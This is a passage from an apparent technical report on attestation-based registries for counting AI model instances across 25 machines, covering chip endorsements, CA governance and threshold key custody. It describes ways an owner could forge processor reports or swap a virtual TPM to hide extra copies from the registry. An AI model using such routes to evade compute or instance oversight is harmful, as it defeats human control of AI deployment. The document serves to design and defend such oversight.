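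Google had no such endorsement for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines when the Ritual employee wrote. Google publishes the firmware for these machines, and the employee points out that somebody could run it on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google. The tokens from Google's Confidential Space do serve as endorsements, but it runs only containers (packaged applications), not whole virtual machines. Google was reportedly working on a way to link TDX reports to its own machines.

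AMD lets enrolled cloud companies load a signing key into their machines to use in place of each chip's own key. AWS uses such keys on its SEV-SNP virtual machines. AMD derives the key for each company and issues a certificate that names the company but not the individual chip, which makes it less useful to a registry that needs to tell 25 chips apart. The endorsement also depends on AMD, which holds the secret it derives the key from.

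Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, is the most relevant to the registry because the signer doesn't have to be Intel or a cloud company. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft standard, July 2026) defines it as a signed statement that links one platform's identifier to a named owner. If the machine's attestation evidence contains the same identifier, the verifier adds the owner's name to the result.

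The statement contains an owner's name and a period of validity, but no address. The draft allows one party to sign on another's behalf and lets relying parties decide whose signatures to accept. Because the owner is the party under suspicion, the registry would accept only an inspector's signature. This would put Sakurai's proposal for certifying chip identifiers into a standard format.

Even then the endorsement can become outdated. Bronk and colleagues provide no way to revoke an individual endorsement, and Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default. The identifier and the endorsement would still match if the owner moved the machine a week after the inspection, or extracted its keys and forged its reports. A factory reset creates a new identifier and so invalidates the old endorsement, but the owner decides whether to do one. Endorsements that last weeks would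 suit the registry better.

It is unclear whether Intel has shipped this. The Ritual employee described it as a specification without released tools. The later draft refers to an Intel program for creating endorsements and another for checking them, but its section for recording implementations is empty. Several blockchain projects have started Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. Only this basic level operates so far, and it scales poorly because it requires checking every processor, though it might suit a registry with 25 machines.

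| Endorsement | Who signs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | AWS | Shipped |
| Azure's virtual TPM certificates | Microsoft | Shipped |
| Google's Confidential Space token | Google | Shipped, for containers only |
| AMD's key for a cloud provider | AMD, naming the provider | Shipped |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner or another party that the relying party accepts | Draft, with no recorded deployment |
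| Proof of Cloud | Human witnesses | Early, basic level only |

### Requiring two independent roots

An endorsement adds a fact that the processor's report lacks. Some designers also want separate evidence about what the report already covers, from hardware that does not depend on the processor maker's root. They usually propose a TPM, which many servers already contain and which can sign a record of the software the machine loaded at startup.

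The software foundation CNCF has published one such design. A physical TPM holds a private key that never leaves it, and an authority chosen by the customer certifies the matching public key. The TPM and the authority then certify the key of a virtual TPM inside each protected virtual machine. A verifier can request reports from both the virtual TPM and the processor. The design is in production on processors from Hygon, a Chinese chipmaker, but versions for AMD and Intel were still in development.

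Suppose a thief has stolen an Intel signing key and wants to impersonate a hospital's server from another country. The thief can forge the processor's report but does not have the server's TPM. If the hospital's partners require both reports and proof that both come from the same machine, the thief fails, because the second root has removed a single point of trust. If they accept either report, they are worse off than with one root, because the thief can choose which one to forge.

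The second root helps the registry less, because the party it suspects owns the TPM. An owner with an accomplice at Intel could forge the processor's report and get the other report from the genuine TPM in the same machine. In the CNCF design, the virtual TPM requests its certificate through the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, and the owner may control that program. Without real protection from the processor, the owner could apparently substitute a fake virtual TPM and have the physical one vouch for it. The physical TPM's record of what the machine loaded might still expose the owner. But a TPM stores the measurements that other components send it, so an owner with physical access could try to send it false ones.

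Sometimes both roots of trust come from the same company. AMD's processors have a firmware TPM built in, so a customer who demands reports from both the processor and the TPM is trusting AMD for both. Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CCxTrust*, add that researchers have extracted protected keys from AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the voltage.

Shang and colleagues avoided this in their prototype, which pairs an AMD server with a TPM chip. But a single certificate authority for the whole cluster registers both the processor and the TPM, and later checks rely on that authority without following AMD's certificate chain. Whoever runs it could register a fake machine under both roots. This is reasonable for their purpose of giving users control over the system they have to trust, but not for the registry if the owner of the machines ran the authority.

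Even if both Intel's and Nvidia's roots are required, neither can make up for a failure of the other, because each authenticates a different device. If somebody forges the Intel report, a genuine report from the graphics processor cannot confirm that the hosting program is enforcing its limit of four.

One could also run the same work on Intel and AMD machines and compare the answers. As long as one machine computes correctly, a wrong answer from the other will show up as a mismatch. This works for calculations but not for counting minds, because the second run might be another instance of the mind, and matching answers don't show whether copies are running elsewhere.

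So the number of roots matters less than whether any one organisation, with the owner's help, could produce everything the verifier asks for.

### How much an independent verifier changes

A registry with an independent verifier still depends on the chipmaker. TEE.fail describes using an extracted key to forge a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and the report verified at Intel's highest level, "UpToDate". The paper also covers a setup close to such a registry, a test deployment of Automata. Automata checks DCAP reports on blockchains independently of Intel's own service, and it also accepted forged reports.

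This could happen without any dishonesty by Automata, because the signatures were valid and more verifiers applying the same rules would have reached the same answer. The result would also be the same if Intel signed a certificate for a chip that did not exist, or if somebody used Intel's copy of a real chip's secret. Comparing the measurements with those of the approved program would have caught the nonsensical ones, but a forger can copy the approved values just as easily.

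A verifier can protect the registry better if it applies conditions that do not come from Intel, such as the registry's own list of chips or a recent endorsement from an inspector. According to the Ritual employee, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them.

The verifier also depends on Intel for current certificates and lists, and Intel decides how long each version of the download service will run. *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, a notice posted by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, moved the closing date for two old versions from 31 October 2025 to 30 April 2026. A verifier still using those versions after they closed would lose its source of fresh data.

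With an independent verifier, the registry no longer has to accept Intel's verdict on a report, and Intel doesn't have to learn which program the registry is checking. The registry still has to take Intel's word that each chip is real, that nobody has misused the secrets Intel keeps, and that the trusted-version list is accurate.

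## Binding the key holder with the rules used for web certificate authorities

Web browsers depend on outside companies much as the registry depends on Intel. A browser can't work out which key belongs to a bank, so it relies on a certificate authority (CA), a company that checks who controls a web address and signs a certificate for that site's key. ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* explains that a public CA can certify almost any address unless it is technically restricted. One careless CA can therefore endanger almost any website, including those that buy their certificates from another CA.

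Browser makers have spent more than a decade developing rules for web certificate authorities. A registry could try to hold Intel, AMD and Nvidia to the same rules, but it would lack the browser makers' main means of enforcing them.

### How browser makers govern certificate authorities

Every browser relies on a root store, a list of the root certificates it accepts. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each run a root programme, which decides which certificate authorities (CAs) to add to the list or remove from it. Browser makers and CAs also vote on the Baseline Requirements through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. These rules cover how a CA must check that a customer controls an address and how it must guard its keys. They also require a CA to revoke a bad certificate within 24 hours if somebody has stolen the key, and within five days for most other faults.

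Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) adds further conditions. A CA has to:

- undergo a full audit at least once a year, with no gaps, from the day it generates a key until it destroys the key or the root leaves the list
- report incidents in public on Mozilla's bug tracker, however minor it thinks they are
- tell Google at least 30 days before a sale, because a buyer does not automatically inherit the trust
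- replace its root keys before they are 15 years old.

Google also expects each root to bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and it judges this itself. If it loses confidence in a CA, it can remove the CA's root immediately or phase it out. During a phase-out, Chrome accepts certificates issued up to a cut-off date until they expire and rejects any issued later. Chrome dates each certificate by public logs because a CA could write a false date in the certificate.

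### Certificate Transparency

Those logs belong to a system called Certificate Transparency, which makes CAs issue their certificates in public view:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that stops browsers from accepting it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to public logs run by different organisations.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
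4. The CA puts the timestamps in the final certificate and signs it.
5. The browser checks the logs' signatures and rejects any certificate with too few timestamps.
6. Monitors, which website owners and security companies run, download the new entries and look for certificates that nobody ordered.

The logs are append-only. A log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains:

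parent = H(left ‖ right)

The log's operator signs that last hash, which would change if any entry changed. To prove that a log of a billion entries includes a particular certificate, the operator supplies about 30 hashes (log₂ of a billion), from which anyone can recompute the last one. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, so monitors have to compare the signed hashes they receive.

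Certificate Transparency lets the victim of a false certificate find out after a CA has issued it, if somebody is watching, but does not stop the CA from issuing it. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the internet security company Cloudflare, describes how Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's own internet addresses between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them only when outsiders reported them, and it found no evidence of misuse.

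It also protects only software that requires the timestamps. Many programs other than browsers do not require them, according to an advisory quoted in Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*. An attacker could use an unlogged certificate against those programs and leave nothing for a monitor to find.

### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose customers included the Dutch government. In July 2011 intruders in its network began making certificates for Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and others. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the browser makers. The break-in became public in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted about a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to certify Google's sites. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft each decided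 to drop DigiNotar and began within about two days. Mozilla exempted the Dutch government's certificates for the first few days. According to ITLDC, Mozilla initially reported more than 200 fraudulent certificates and a later investigation identified 531, but DigiNotar's logging was too poor to establish the exact total. The company went bankrupt that September.

Symantec was far larger, with perhaps a third of the web's valid certificates in the mid-2010s. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched the public logs and found certificates that Symantec had issued without the address owners' permission. Symantec counted 127 bad certificates. Google argued that at least 30,000 were suspect because Symantec had let four outside organisations approve certificates without supervising them properly. Symantec called that figure exaggerated. After months of public argument, Google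 decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates. Chrome rejected the older ones from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's report. Symantec sold its certificate business to another CA, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates with its own.

Entrust lost its place as a trusted certificate authority because of compliance failures, not a break-in. Public incident reports revealed the faults, including one in 2024 about some 26,000 certificates that lacked a required field and that Entrust was slow to revoke. Google announced its decision on 27 June 2024. 9to5Google's *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year* (2024) quotes Google as citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. The article gave 1 November as the cut-off for new certificates, but Google (2024) later listed 11 November. Certificates could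 then last 398 days, so the last trusted ones expired in December 2025, more than 17 months after the announcement. Mozilla separately decided to remove Entrust a few weeks after Google did.

The browser makers acted within days when criminals might be using false certificates. They gave websites months to switch to another certificate authority when the fault was repeated carelessness, because removing the authority abruptly would mostly have hurt its customers.

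### Removals in 2025 and 2026

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in about two months. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons that Google gave for distrusting Entrust.

Some roots are removed even though the certificate authority did nothing wrong. On 15 April 2026 browsers and operating systems finished dropping DigiCert's oldest roots. Cloudflare's *DigiCert Legacy Root (G1) distrust by major browsers* says that DigiCert had announced the change in 2023 and had issued from newer roots since 2020, so affected customers needed only a routine replacement. In July 2026 Google notified the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional that it had breached a more technical rule. Firmaprofesional (2026) reported that some of its intermediate authorities did not meet Chrome's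 requirement to serve only websites. Google's policy sets a cut-off 90 days after Google detects such a breach.

The eMudhra case, in October 2026, was much more serious. eMudhra, an Indian CA, had generated a batch of intermediate keys in April 2025. A private key of this type should be a random number more than 100 digits long, but Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that eight of eMudhra's were smaller than 256, including one that was just 4. Anyone could recover them from the public certificates in under a second and then issue certificates for any website.

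A researcher known as Wayne found the flaw on 17 October while checking a public database of CA certificates. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight certificates that day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. About 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing.

The keys had been public for about 18 months and had passed two audit cycles, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. One line of eMudhra's own script had cut each key down to its first byte, and nobody compared the result with the original during the key ceremony, the formal procedure for generating keys. eMudhra pointed out that the Baseline Requirements did not demand such a comparison. It also withdrew an earlier assurance about other keys after finding that their secret parts had been in a computer's ordinary memory during the ceremony.

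In November Google decided to stop trusting new certificates from eMudhra's one remaining root in Chrome. Nobody had shown that the root's key was weak, but Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys. eMudhra had already announced that it was leaving the business.

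### Which rules would work on a chipmaker

Attestation has no equivalent of the four root programmes. Each verifier chooses which roots to accept, and in practice verifiers accept the chipmakers' own. The registry could publish conditions for accepting a chipmaker's root. It would have far more influence if Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of processors, adopted the same conditions.

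The Baseline Requirements forbid a CA to generate the key pair for a website's certificate, so the CA should never hold the private key. A similar rule for chipmakers would change Intel's practice considerably, because it would ban the copies of provisioning root keys from which Intel can compute chip keys. Intel would then need another way to certify the new keys that follow a security update, which would probably mean redesigning future processors. For existing processors, outsiders would have to trust Intel or an auditor that the copies had been deleted.

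#### Audits

Audits of the kind used for web certificate authorities would work fairly well for chipmakers. An auditor could watch Intel generate its signing keys and check who can reach the stored chip secrets. They could also compare the number of chips the factory made with the number Intel certified, which would help expose false chip certificates.

The registry should ask for the details of the auditor's tests as well as the conclusion. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) says that ordinary audit reports generally reveal little about the specific controls and how the auditor tested them. For audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla will require CAs that serve websites to obtain a detailed report that covers the controls, the tests, their results and any exceptions. The same kind of report on Intel would show whether the auditor had examined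 the chip secrets, which the usual criteria for web CAs were not written to cover.

Even then, two audit cycles missed eMudhra's keys, and an outsider found them by testing public data. This is a reason to publish chip certificates as well as audit the company that issues them.

The blog Unmitigated Risk, whose author has long worked on web certificates, suggests relying less on annual audits and more on attestation. If a certificate authority ran open-source software on attesting hardware, outsiders could verify what the software did. Intel could run its certification service this way, but it would have to use another company's chips because it could forge attestation reports from its own.

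#### A public log of chip certificates

Intel could send each chip certificate to public logs before issuing it, and verifiers could reject reports from any chip whose certificate lacked the logs' timestamps. No chipmaker appears to do this. Apple does something similar for the software on the servers behind its AI features. According to Unmitigated Risk, it publishes every production build in a transparency log, and users' devices connect only to servers whose attested measurements match an entry. This shows that a company can enforce logging through attestation, at least for software.

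On the web, a bank can recognise a false certificate for its address because it knows which certificates it ordered. But nobody outside Intel knows which processors exist, so outsiders could not recognise a false entry in the log.

The registry can detect a forgery more easily than most relying parties because it has a list of the 25 chips it expects. To get past that list, the forger has to reuse the identifier of a declared machine. On a single-processor machine, the fuses and version numbers determine the chip key, so two different keys in the log for the same chip and version would be good evidence of a forgery. The forger could avoid this by using version numbers for which the machine had no certificate yet, but a certificate for a version the owner never installed would also be suspicious.

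Outsiders could use the log to test chip keys for the kind of weakness Wayne found. They could also compare the number of certificates a chipmaker issued with its audited production figures.

A log cannot reveal forgeries that need no new certificate, whether the forger uses Intel's copy of a chip's secret or a key that an owner has extracted from a machine.

Logging also exposes private information, since chip certificates identify machines and a complete list would disclose how many processors Intel sells. The logs could instead hold a salted hash of each certificate (one computed with random data added), and the machine could reveal the original to its verifier. But outsiders could no longer test the keys or look for duplicates. Publishing the keys and identifiers while withholding the buyers' names seems the better compromise for a registry, though cloud companies may object.

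Web engineers are developing certificates that cannot exist outside a log. *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* (Ahmed) describes a design in which the CA signs one hash for a whole batch of certificates, and each website presents a short proof that its entry is in the batch. Google was testing about 1,000 of these certificates and planned a wider launch in 2027. The design might suit Intel, which already issues chip certificates in advance and has data centres store them.

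Trusted-version lists and revocation lists would be the easiest to log because there are few of them and they contain little private information. Logging them would also stop Intel from showing one customer a different list from everyone else's.

#### Incident reports and deadlines

Chipmakers could publish incident reports with little difficulty. If a signing key were stolen, for example, the company could report when the theft happened, which certificates it affected and what the company had changed. Deadlines for withdrawing trust are harder to apply. A website can install a new certificate after a CA revokes its old one, but when Intel marks a firmware version as out of date, every machine that still runs it may fail its checks until the owner updates it. This gives Intel a reason to delay, and it has done so. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022 researchers found vulnerable SGX machines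 still passing as trusted months after the flaws became public.

A fixed deadline would at least make the delay visible. A registry could set its own, for instance by refusing reports from any version with a publicly known flaw after 30 days, regardless of the version's status on Intel's list. An update cannot help if an attacker has extracted a secret from the fuses. In March 2026, a researcher announced that he had done this on Gemini Lake, one of Intel's low-power consumer chips. Nobody has demonstrated the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

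#### Replacing old keys

Chrome's 15-year limit would be a large change for Intel, whose root certificate expires at the end of 2049. Intel could make a planned replacement without changing the chips by signing the new root with the old one, as Google requires of CAs, and reissuing the certificates below it.

The web can change faster than that. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys that use P-256, a widely used type of elliptic-curve key, from 15 March 2027, just over three months later. The Argentine news site El Destape reports in *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas* that about a quarter of the certificates Chrome trusts depend on such keys, but more than 99% of those will expire before the deadline.

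Intel's DCAP certificates use P-256 from the root down to the chip. To stop using it, Intel would have to update the program that derives chip keys, and owners would have to install the update. Intel would also have to certify a new key for every machine and persuade every verifier to accept a new root.

### Why removal is a weak threat

CAs follow the rules because a browser maker can put them out of business. If Chrome drops a CA, that CA's customers can buy certificates from another, often within a day. An Intel machine cannot get a certificate from AMD, because only Intel can confirm that an Intel processor is genuine. If verifiers dropped Intel's root, every hospital and bank that relied on Intel machines would have to replace them or give up attestation.

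Both Intel and the verifiers know this. Even on the web, where Symantec's customers had plenty of other CAs to choose from, browsers removed Symantec gradually, partly because of its size.

Verifiers might also fail to act together. Browsers update themselves, but attestation verifiers are more like the many other programs that do not. After the eMudhra discovery, iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* reported that curl, a download tool supplied with macOS, still accepted the bad certificates because it used its own list of roots. Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates* reported that programs written in the Go language needed rebuilding. A data centre that checks reports with its own copy of Intel's library would likewise have to remove the root itself.

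### Distrusting only new chips

Verifiers could instead distrust only the chips a company makes after a cut-off date, as browsers do with certificates when they phase out a CA. Existing machines would keep working, so a hospital would not have to throw away its servers. The chipmaker would lose future sales, which is a serious threat to a company that depends on selling processors.

The cut-off needs a date that the chipmaker cannot falsify. The Chinese CA WoSign, which Mozilla and Google removed in 2016 and 2017, had backdated certificates to get around an earlier deadline. When Wilson (2024) set out Mozilla's cut-off for an Austrian CA in *Distrust dates for GLOBALTRUST 2020 CA*, a participant asked whether Firefox would rely on the date in the certificate or on the log's timestamp. Without a log, Intel could backdate a chip's certificate and nobody outside the company would know. A log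 of chip certificates would therefore have to exist before anyone needed to impose the cut-off.

Certificate dates alone would not be enough, because an old chip needs a new certificate after a security update. The rule would have to accept any chip whose identifier was in the log before the cut-off, even if its certificate was issued later. Verifiers would still need the distrusted company's revocation lists and version lists, possibly for many years. On the web, certificates now last at most 200 days, and Unmitigated Risk reports that the limit will fall to 47 days by March 2029. Chip certificates can last seven years, so if verifiers stopped accepting new Intel chips in January 2027, certificates issued just before then could remain valid into 2034.

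The penalty suits a company that has been careless or secretive, but it does not help if a thief has stolen the secrets of chips already in use, because verifiers would go on trusting those chips.

Customers would bear part of the burden. A company with 25 Intel machines that wanted five more would have to buy another maker's, adapt its software and handle two kinds of report. That is feasible between Intel and AMD, whose server processors compete directly. It is much harder for a company that depends on Nvidia's graphics processors, so the threat would be least effective against the chipmaker that matters most to large AI models.

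### When governments want a say in the list

All of this assumes that whoever keeps the list is free to remove a root. The European Union has partly limited that freedom for browsers. Article 45 of its electronic identity regulation, eIDAS, as amended in 2024, requires browsers to recognise a special kind of website certificate that names the site's legal owner. A national authority must approve the CAs that issue these certificates, and approved CAs go on an EU trusted list. A browser maker with well-founded security concerns about a particular certificate may take precautions against it, but must notify the authorities, who can ask the browser maker to stop if they do not withdraw the CA's approval.

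Supporters say people should be able to see who owns a website, especially before they pay or hand over personal data. They also object to a few mostly American companies deciding which European CAs the public can use. The amended law states that browsers remain free to choose how they encrypt connections and check web addresses, so on this reading they can display the owner's identity without letting the same CA vouch for the connection.

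In late 2023 some 500 researchers warned against the draft. They feared that a government could place a CA on the list and intercept traffic with its help, and that browsers would be unable to remove the CA quickly. Unmitigated Risk gives the example of Fina, the CA that issued the twelve unauthorised certificates. Fina is on the EU list, though among the major root programmes only Microsoft's trusted it for ordinary websites. The blog acknowledges that no mainstream browser uses the EU list to check web addresses, but warns that the regulation could force them to.

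The final wording addresses part of the researchers' objection by separating identity from encryption. But it still lets a public authority press a browser maker to restore recognition it had withdrawn for security reasons. A government with a domestic chip industry could want a similar rule for attestation, and a registry bound by that rule might have to keep accepting reports from a chipmaker it no longer trusted.

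## Splitting the root key among several custodians

Dropping a chipmaker's root punishes the chipmaker for false certificates it has already signed. A registry could also try to prevent the chipmaker from signing them alone by dividing control of the root key among several custodians. In threshold custody, any t of n custodians can sign together, but fewer than t cannot. With a threshold of three out of five, the key remains usable if two custodians are lost, and a thief has to rob or corrupt three.

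### Dividing a secret

Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Any two shares determine the line, and therefore the secret, but one share does not.

Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 16, much as hours do on a clock. A dealer picks a random slope, say 8, which gives the line

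f(x) = 5 + 8x (mod 17).

Custodian 1 receives f(1) = 13. Custodian 2 receives f(2) = 21, which wraps to 4, and custodian 3 receives f(3) = 29, which wraps to 12.

Later, custodians 1 and 3 meet to recover the secret. From custodian 1's point to custodian 3's, the line changes by 12 − 13 = −1, which is 16 modulo 17. That change covers two steps, so the slope is 16 ÷ 2 = 8. One step back from custodian 1's point, the line's value is 13 − 8 = 5, which is the secret.

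They could also have used a weighted sum:

(10 × 13) + (8 × 12) = 226 = 5 (mod 17).

The weights 10 and 8 depend only on which custodians take part, so anyone can work them out.

Custodian 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share alone, because for each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope gives a line that passes through 13 at x = 1. Real schemes use a far larger modulus, and for a quorum of t they replace the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1.

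This method is weak because the custodians have to combine their shares on one computer to use the key. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key and use it without the custodians from then on. The dealer who split the key also knew all of it at the start.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signing avoids both problems, because no computer ever holds the whole key. The custodians begin with distributed key generation, which replaces the dealer. Each makes up their own line, and in this example custodian 1 chooses 2 + 3x, custodian 2 chooses 4 + x and custodian 3 chooses 16 + 4x. Each then privately tells every other custodian the line's height at that custodian's number. Custodian 1 has 5 from their own line, receives 5 and 3 (20, wrapped) from the others, and adds all three to get 13. Custodians 2 and 3 get 4 and 12 in the same way.

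The shares are the same as before because the three lines add up to 5 + 8x. But this time nobody has calculated the 5, since each custodian knows only their own contribution of 2, 4 or 16. The custodians also publish commitments to their lines, which let the others detect a false share without seeing the line.

FROST is a protocol for signing with such shares. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's sister body for research, published it as RFC 9591 in 2024. The RFC covers signing and leaves distributed key generation to other specifications. Signing takes two rounds:

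1. Each participating custodian picks two random numbers, d and e, for this signature only, and sends public commitments to them to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each custodian i who approves the message returns

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢc,

where sᵢ is the custodian's share and λᵢ is the weight from the weighted sum. The number ρᵢ is a hash that covers the message and all the commitments, and c is a hash of the combined commitments, the public key and the message.

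The coordinator adds up the responses. The weighted shares sum to the key, so the total is a random number plus c times the key, as in an ordinary Schnorr signature. Verifiers need only one public key and cannot tell that several custodians took part.

The random numbers hide each share, and a custodian who uses the same pair twice may reveal their share. The hash ρ ties each response to one message and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker who ran many signings at once could combine the responses into a signature on a message nobody had approved. A single custodian can still block a signing by returning an invalid response, but the coordinator can identify that custodian and start again with another.

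The mathematics protects the key, but it doesn't stop custodians from approving every request without checking it. If five custodians let their computers sign every request from Intel, Intel can get a false certificate as easily as it could before the key was split.

FROST would also not work with the chipmakers' existing certificates, because Intel's use ECDSA signatures and AMD's root key is an RSA key. Threshold protocols exist for both, but those for ECDSA are more complicated because the custodians have to multiply secret numbers that none of them fully knows, whereas in FROST they mostly add. To use FROST, a chipmaker would have to change which signatures every verifier accepts.

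The US standards institute NIST has not yet standardised any threshold signature. In March 2025 it circulated a second draft of its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, which invites designs for signatures that NIST already standardises and for newer ones. NIST would collect and analyse these designs before setting any standard.

Keys for signatures that resist quantum computers are harder to split. With ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature, the signer has to discard many attempts because publishing them would leak information about the key. The decision to discard depends on secret values, so the custodians have to make it together without revealing their parts. In 2025 Celi, del Pino and colleagues presented a threshold version of ML-DSA for up to six signers. *Threshold Raccoon* (2024) scales to about a thousand, but its signatures are about 13 kilobytes and ML-DSA verifiers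 do not accept them. Keys for SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based signature, are even harder to split, because the custodians would have to compute a very large number of hashes jointly. A chipmaker planning a quantum-resistant root key with several custodians would therefore probably want a small group.

### What people mean by a split key

A company that says it has split its root key could mean that its own staff hold the pieces, that outsiders hold credentials for a device containing the whole key, or that independent bodies hold true shares of the key. The difference matters a great deal to the registry, which suspects that somebody inside the chipmaker might help an owner.

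In the IRTF draft *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, Richardson (2025) describes how a manufacturer can divide a key among its own people, whom he calls key executives. He suggests that the company keep secret their names, the number of shares and the number needed to reconstruct the key, because a criminal could use these details to work out whom to coerce. The company can safely publish the difference between the two numbers, which tells customers how many shares it can lose without losing the key. If it announces three spare shares, for example, the quorum could be four of seven or two of five.

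Splitting the root key among a company's executives is sensible protection against burglars, fires and a single corrupt employee. It doesn't protect against a decision by the company itself, because all the executives work for it. The secrecy that Richardson recommends also prevents outsiders from checking whether the key has really been split.

| Arrangement | Where the whole key exists | Who could misuse it |
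|---|---|---|
| A firm's own staff hold shares | Wherever the staff combine them | The firm |
| Outsiders hold credentials to a device | Inside the device and its backups | Whoever controls the device, if they can bypass or obtain the credentials |
| Independent bodies hold shares and use threshold signing | Nowhere | Any t of the bodies together |

### The DNS root key

The best-documented case of outsiders holding credentials is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An attacker who can falsify DNS answers can send people to the wrong machine. An extension called DNSSEC adds a chain of signatures that starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org.

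ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, controls the top key in DNSSEC through an affiliate and its IANA department. That key signs only the keys of Verisign, the company that signs the root zone. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone with a role in controlling one organisation's key from having a role in controlling the other's.

ICANN uses the root key at ceremonies. It typically holds four a year and streams most of them live (ICANN, *Inside the Room*, 2026). They take place at two guarded sites, which *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) locates in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. At each site the key is inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing its keys.

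Outsiders called trusted community representatives take part. They come from the internet community and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Each site has its own seven crypto officers, who help to activate the device there, and other representatives hold shares for recovering the backups. ICANN sets these quorums:

| Task | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Entering the safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
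| Reaching the device and the credentials | One safe controller from each of two pairs, as well as the people above and below |
| Activating the device | Three of the site's seven crypto officers |
| Rebuilding the key that encrypts the older devices' backups | Five of seven recovery key share holders |

Signing therefore takes at least seven people. A routine ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign generates a file of the public keys it wants signed for the next calendar quarter. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) says that Verisign then sends the file securely to IANA.
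2. The staff open the safe room and the safes.
3. Three crypto officers use physical keys to open their safe deposit boxes and take out their credentials, which are in numbered tamper-evident bags.
4. They insert the credentials into the device one at a time, and the device signs Verisign's keys.
5. The staff switch the device off, and afterwards ICANN reviews the logs.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes the PIN for the crypto officers' cards, which is 11223344 for every card, so the protection comes from the locks, the bags and the people watching each other.

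The backups use true secret sharing. IANA stores encrypted copies of the root key at both sites, and the recovery key share holders keep pieces of the decryption key in places they choose around the world. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their piece. Five of them could rebuild the decryption key, but they would also need ICANN's staff to give them access to the encrypted copies.

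The arrangement has a good record. IANA (2026) reported that the root key's sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception covered the period to 30 November 2025. Assuming that 5% of the trusted people are dishonest, ICANN estimates the chance that a dishonest group large enough to misuse the key exists at less than one in a million.

But ICANN owns the building, the safes and the device. If it wanted to use the key without the crypto officers, it could drill into their boxes. Richardson notes that somebody once had to drill because a vault failed to open. He considers the need to drill an advantage, since drilling is slow and leaves obvious damage, so an attacker couldn't do it quietly. The outsiders therefore couldn't physically stop ICANN from misusing the key, and their main power is to notice misuse and tell the public.

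The US government had considered giving outsiders a larger role. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of a set of diagrams from 2008, shows several root key operators, each holding a share of the key. They would have combined their shares to sign, so the whole key would still have existed in one place during each signing. When the root zone was first signed in 2010, ICANN held the key in its own devices.

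#### The ceremony during the pandemic

In February 2020 ICANN realised that the coronavirus might disrupt the ceremony planned for April in Culpeper. Most of the representatives became unable to travel. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that they live far apart by design, to reduce risk, and meet only for ceremonies.

In March Kim Davies, the head of IANA, asked the technical community about several options. One was to use three representatives' credentials without them present, either by having them send in their box keys or by drilling the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. But requiring the representatives to attend was also risky. ICANN's board warned that parts of the internet could stop working in July if too few people could meet (Murphy, 2020).

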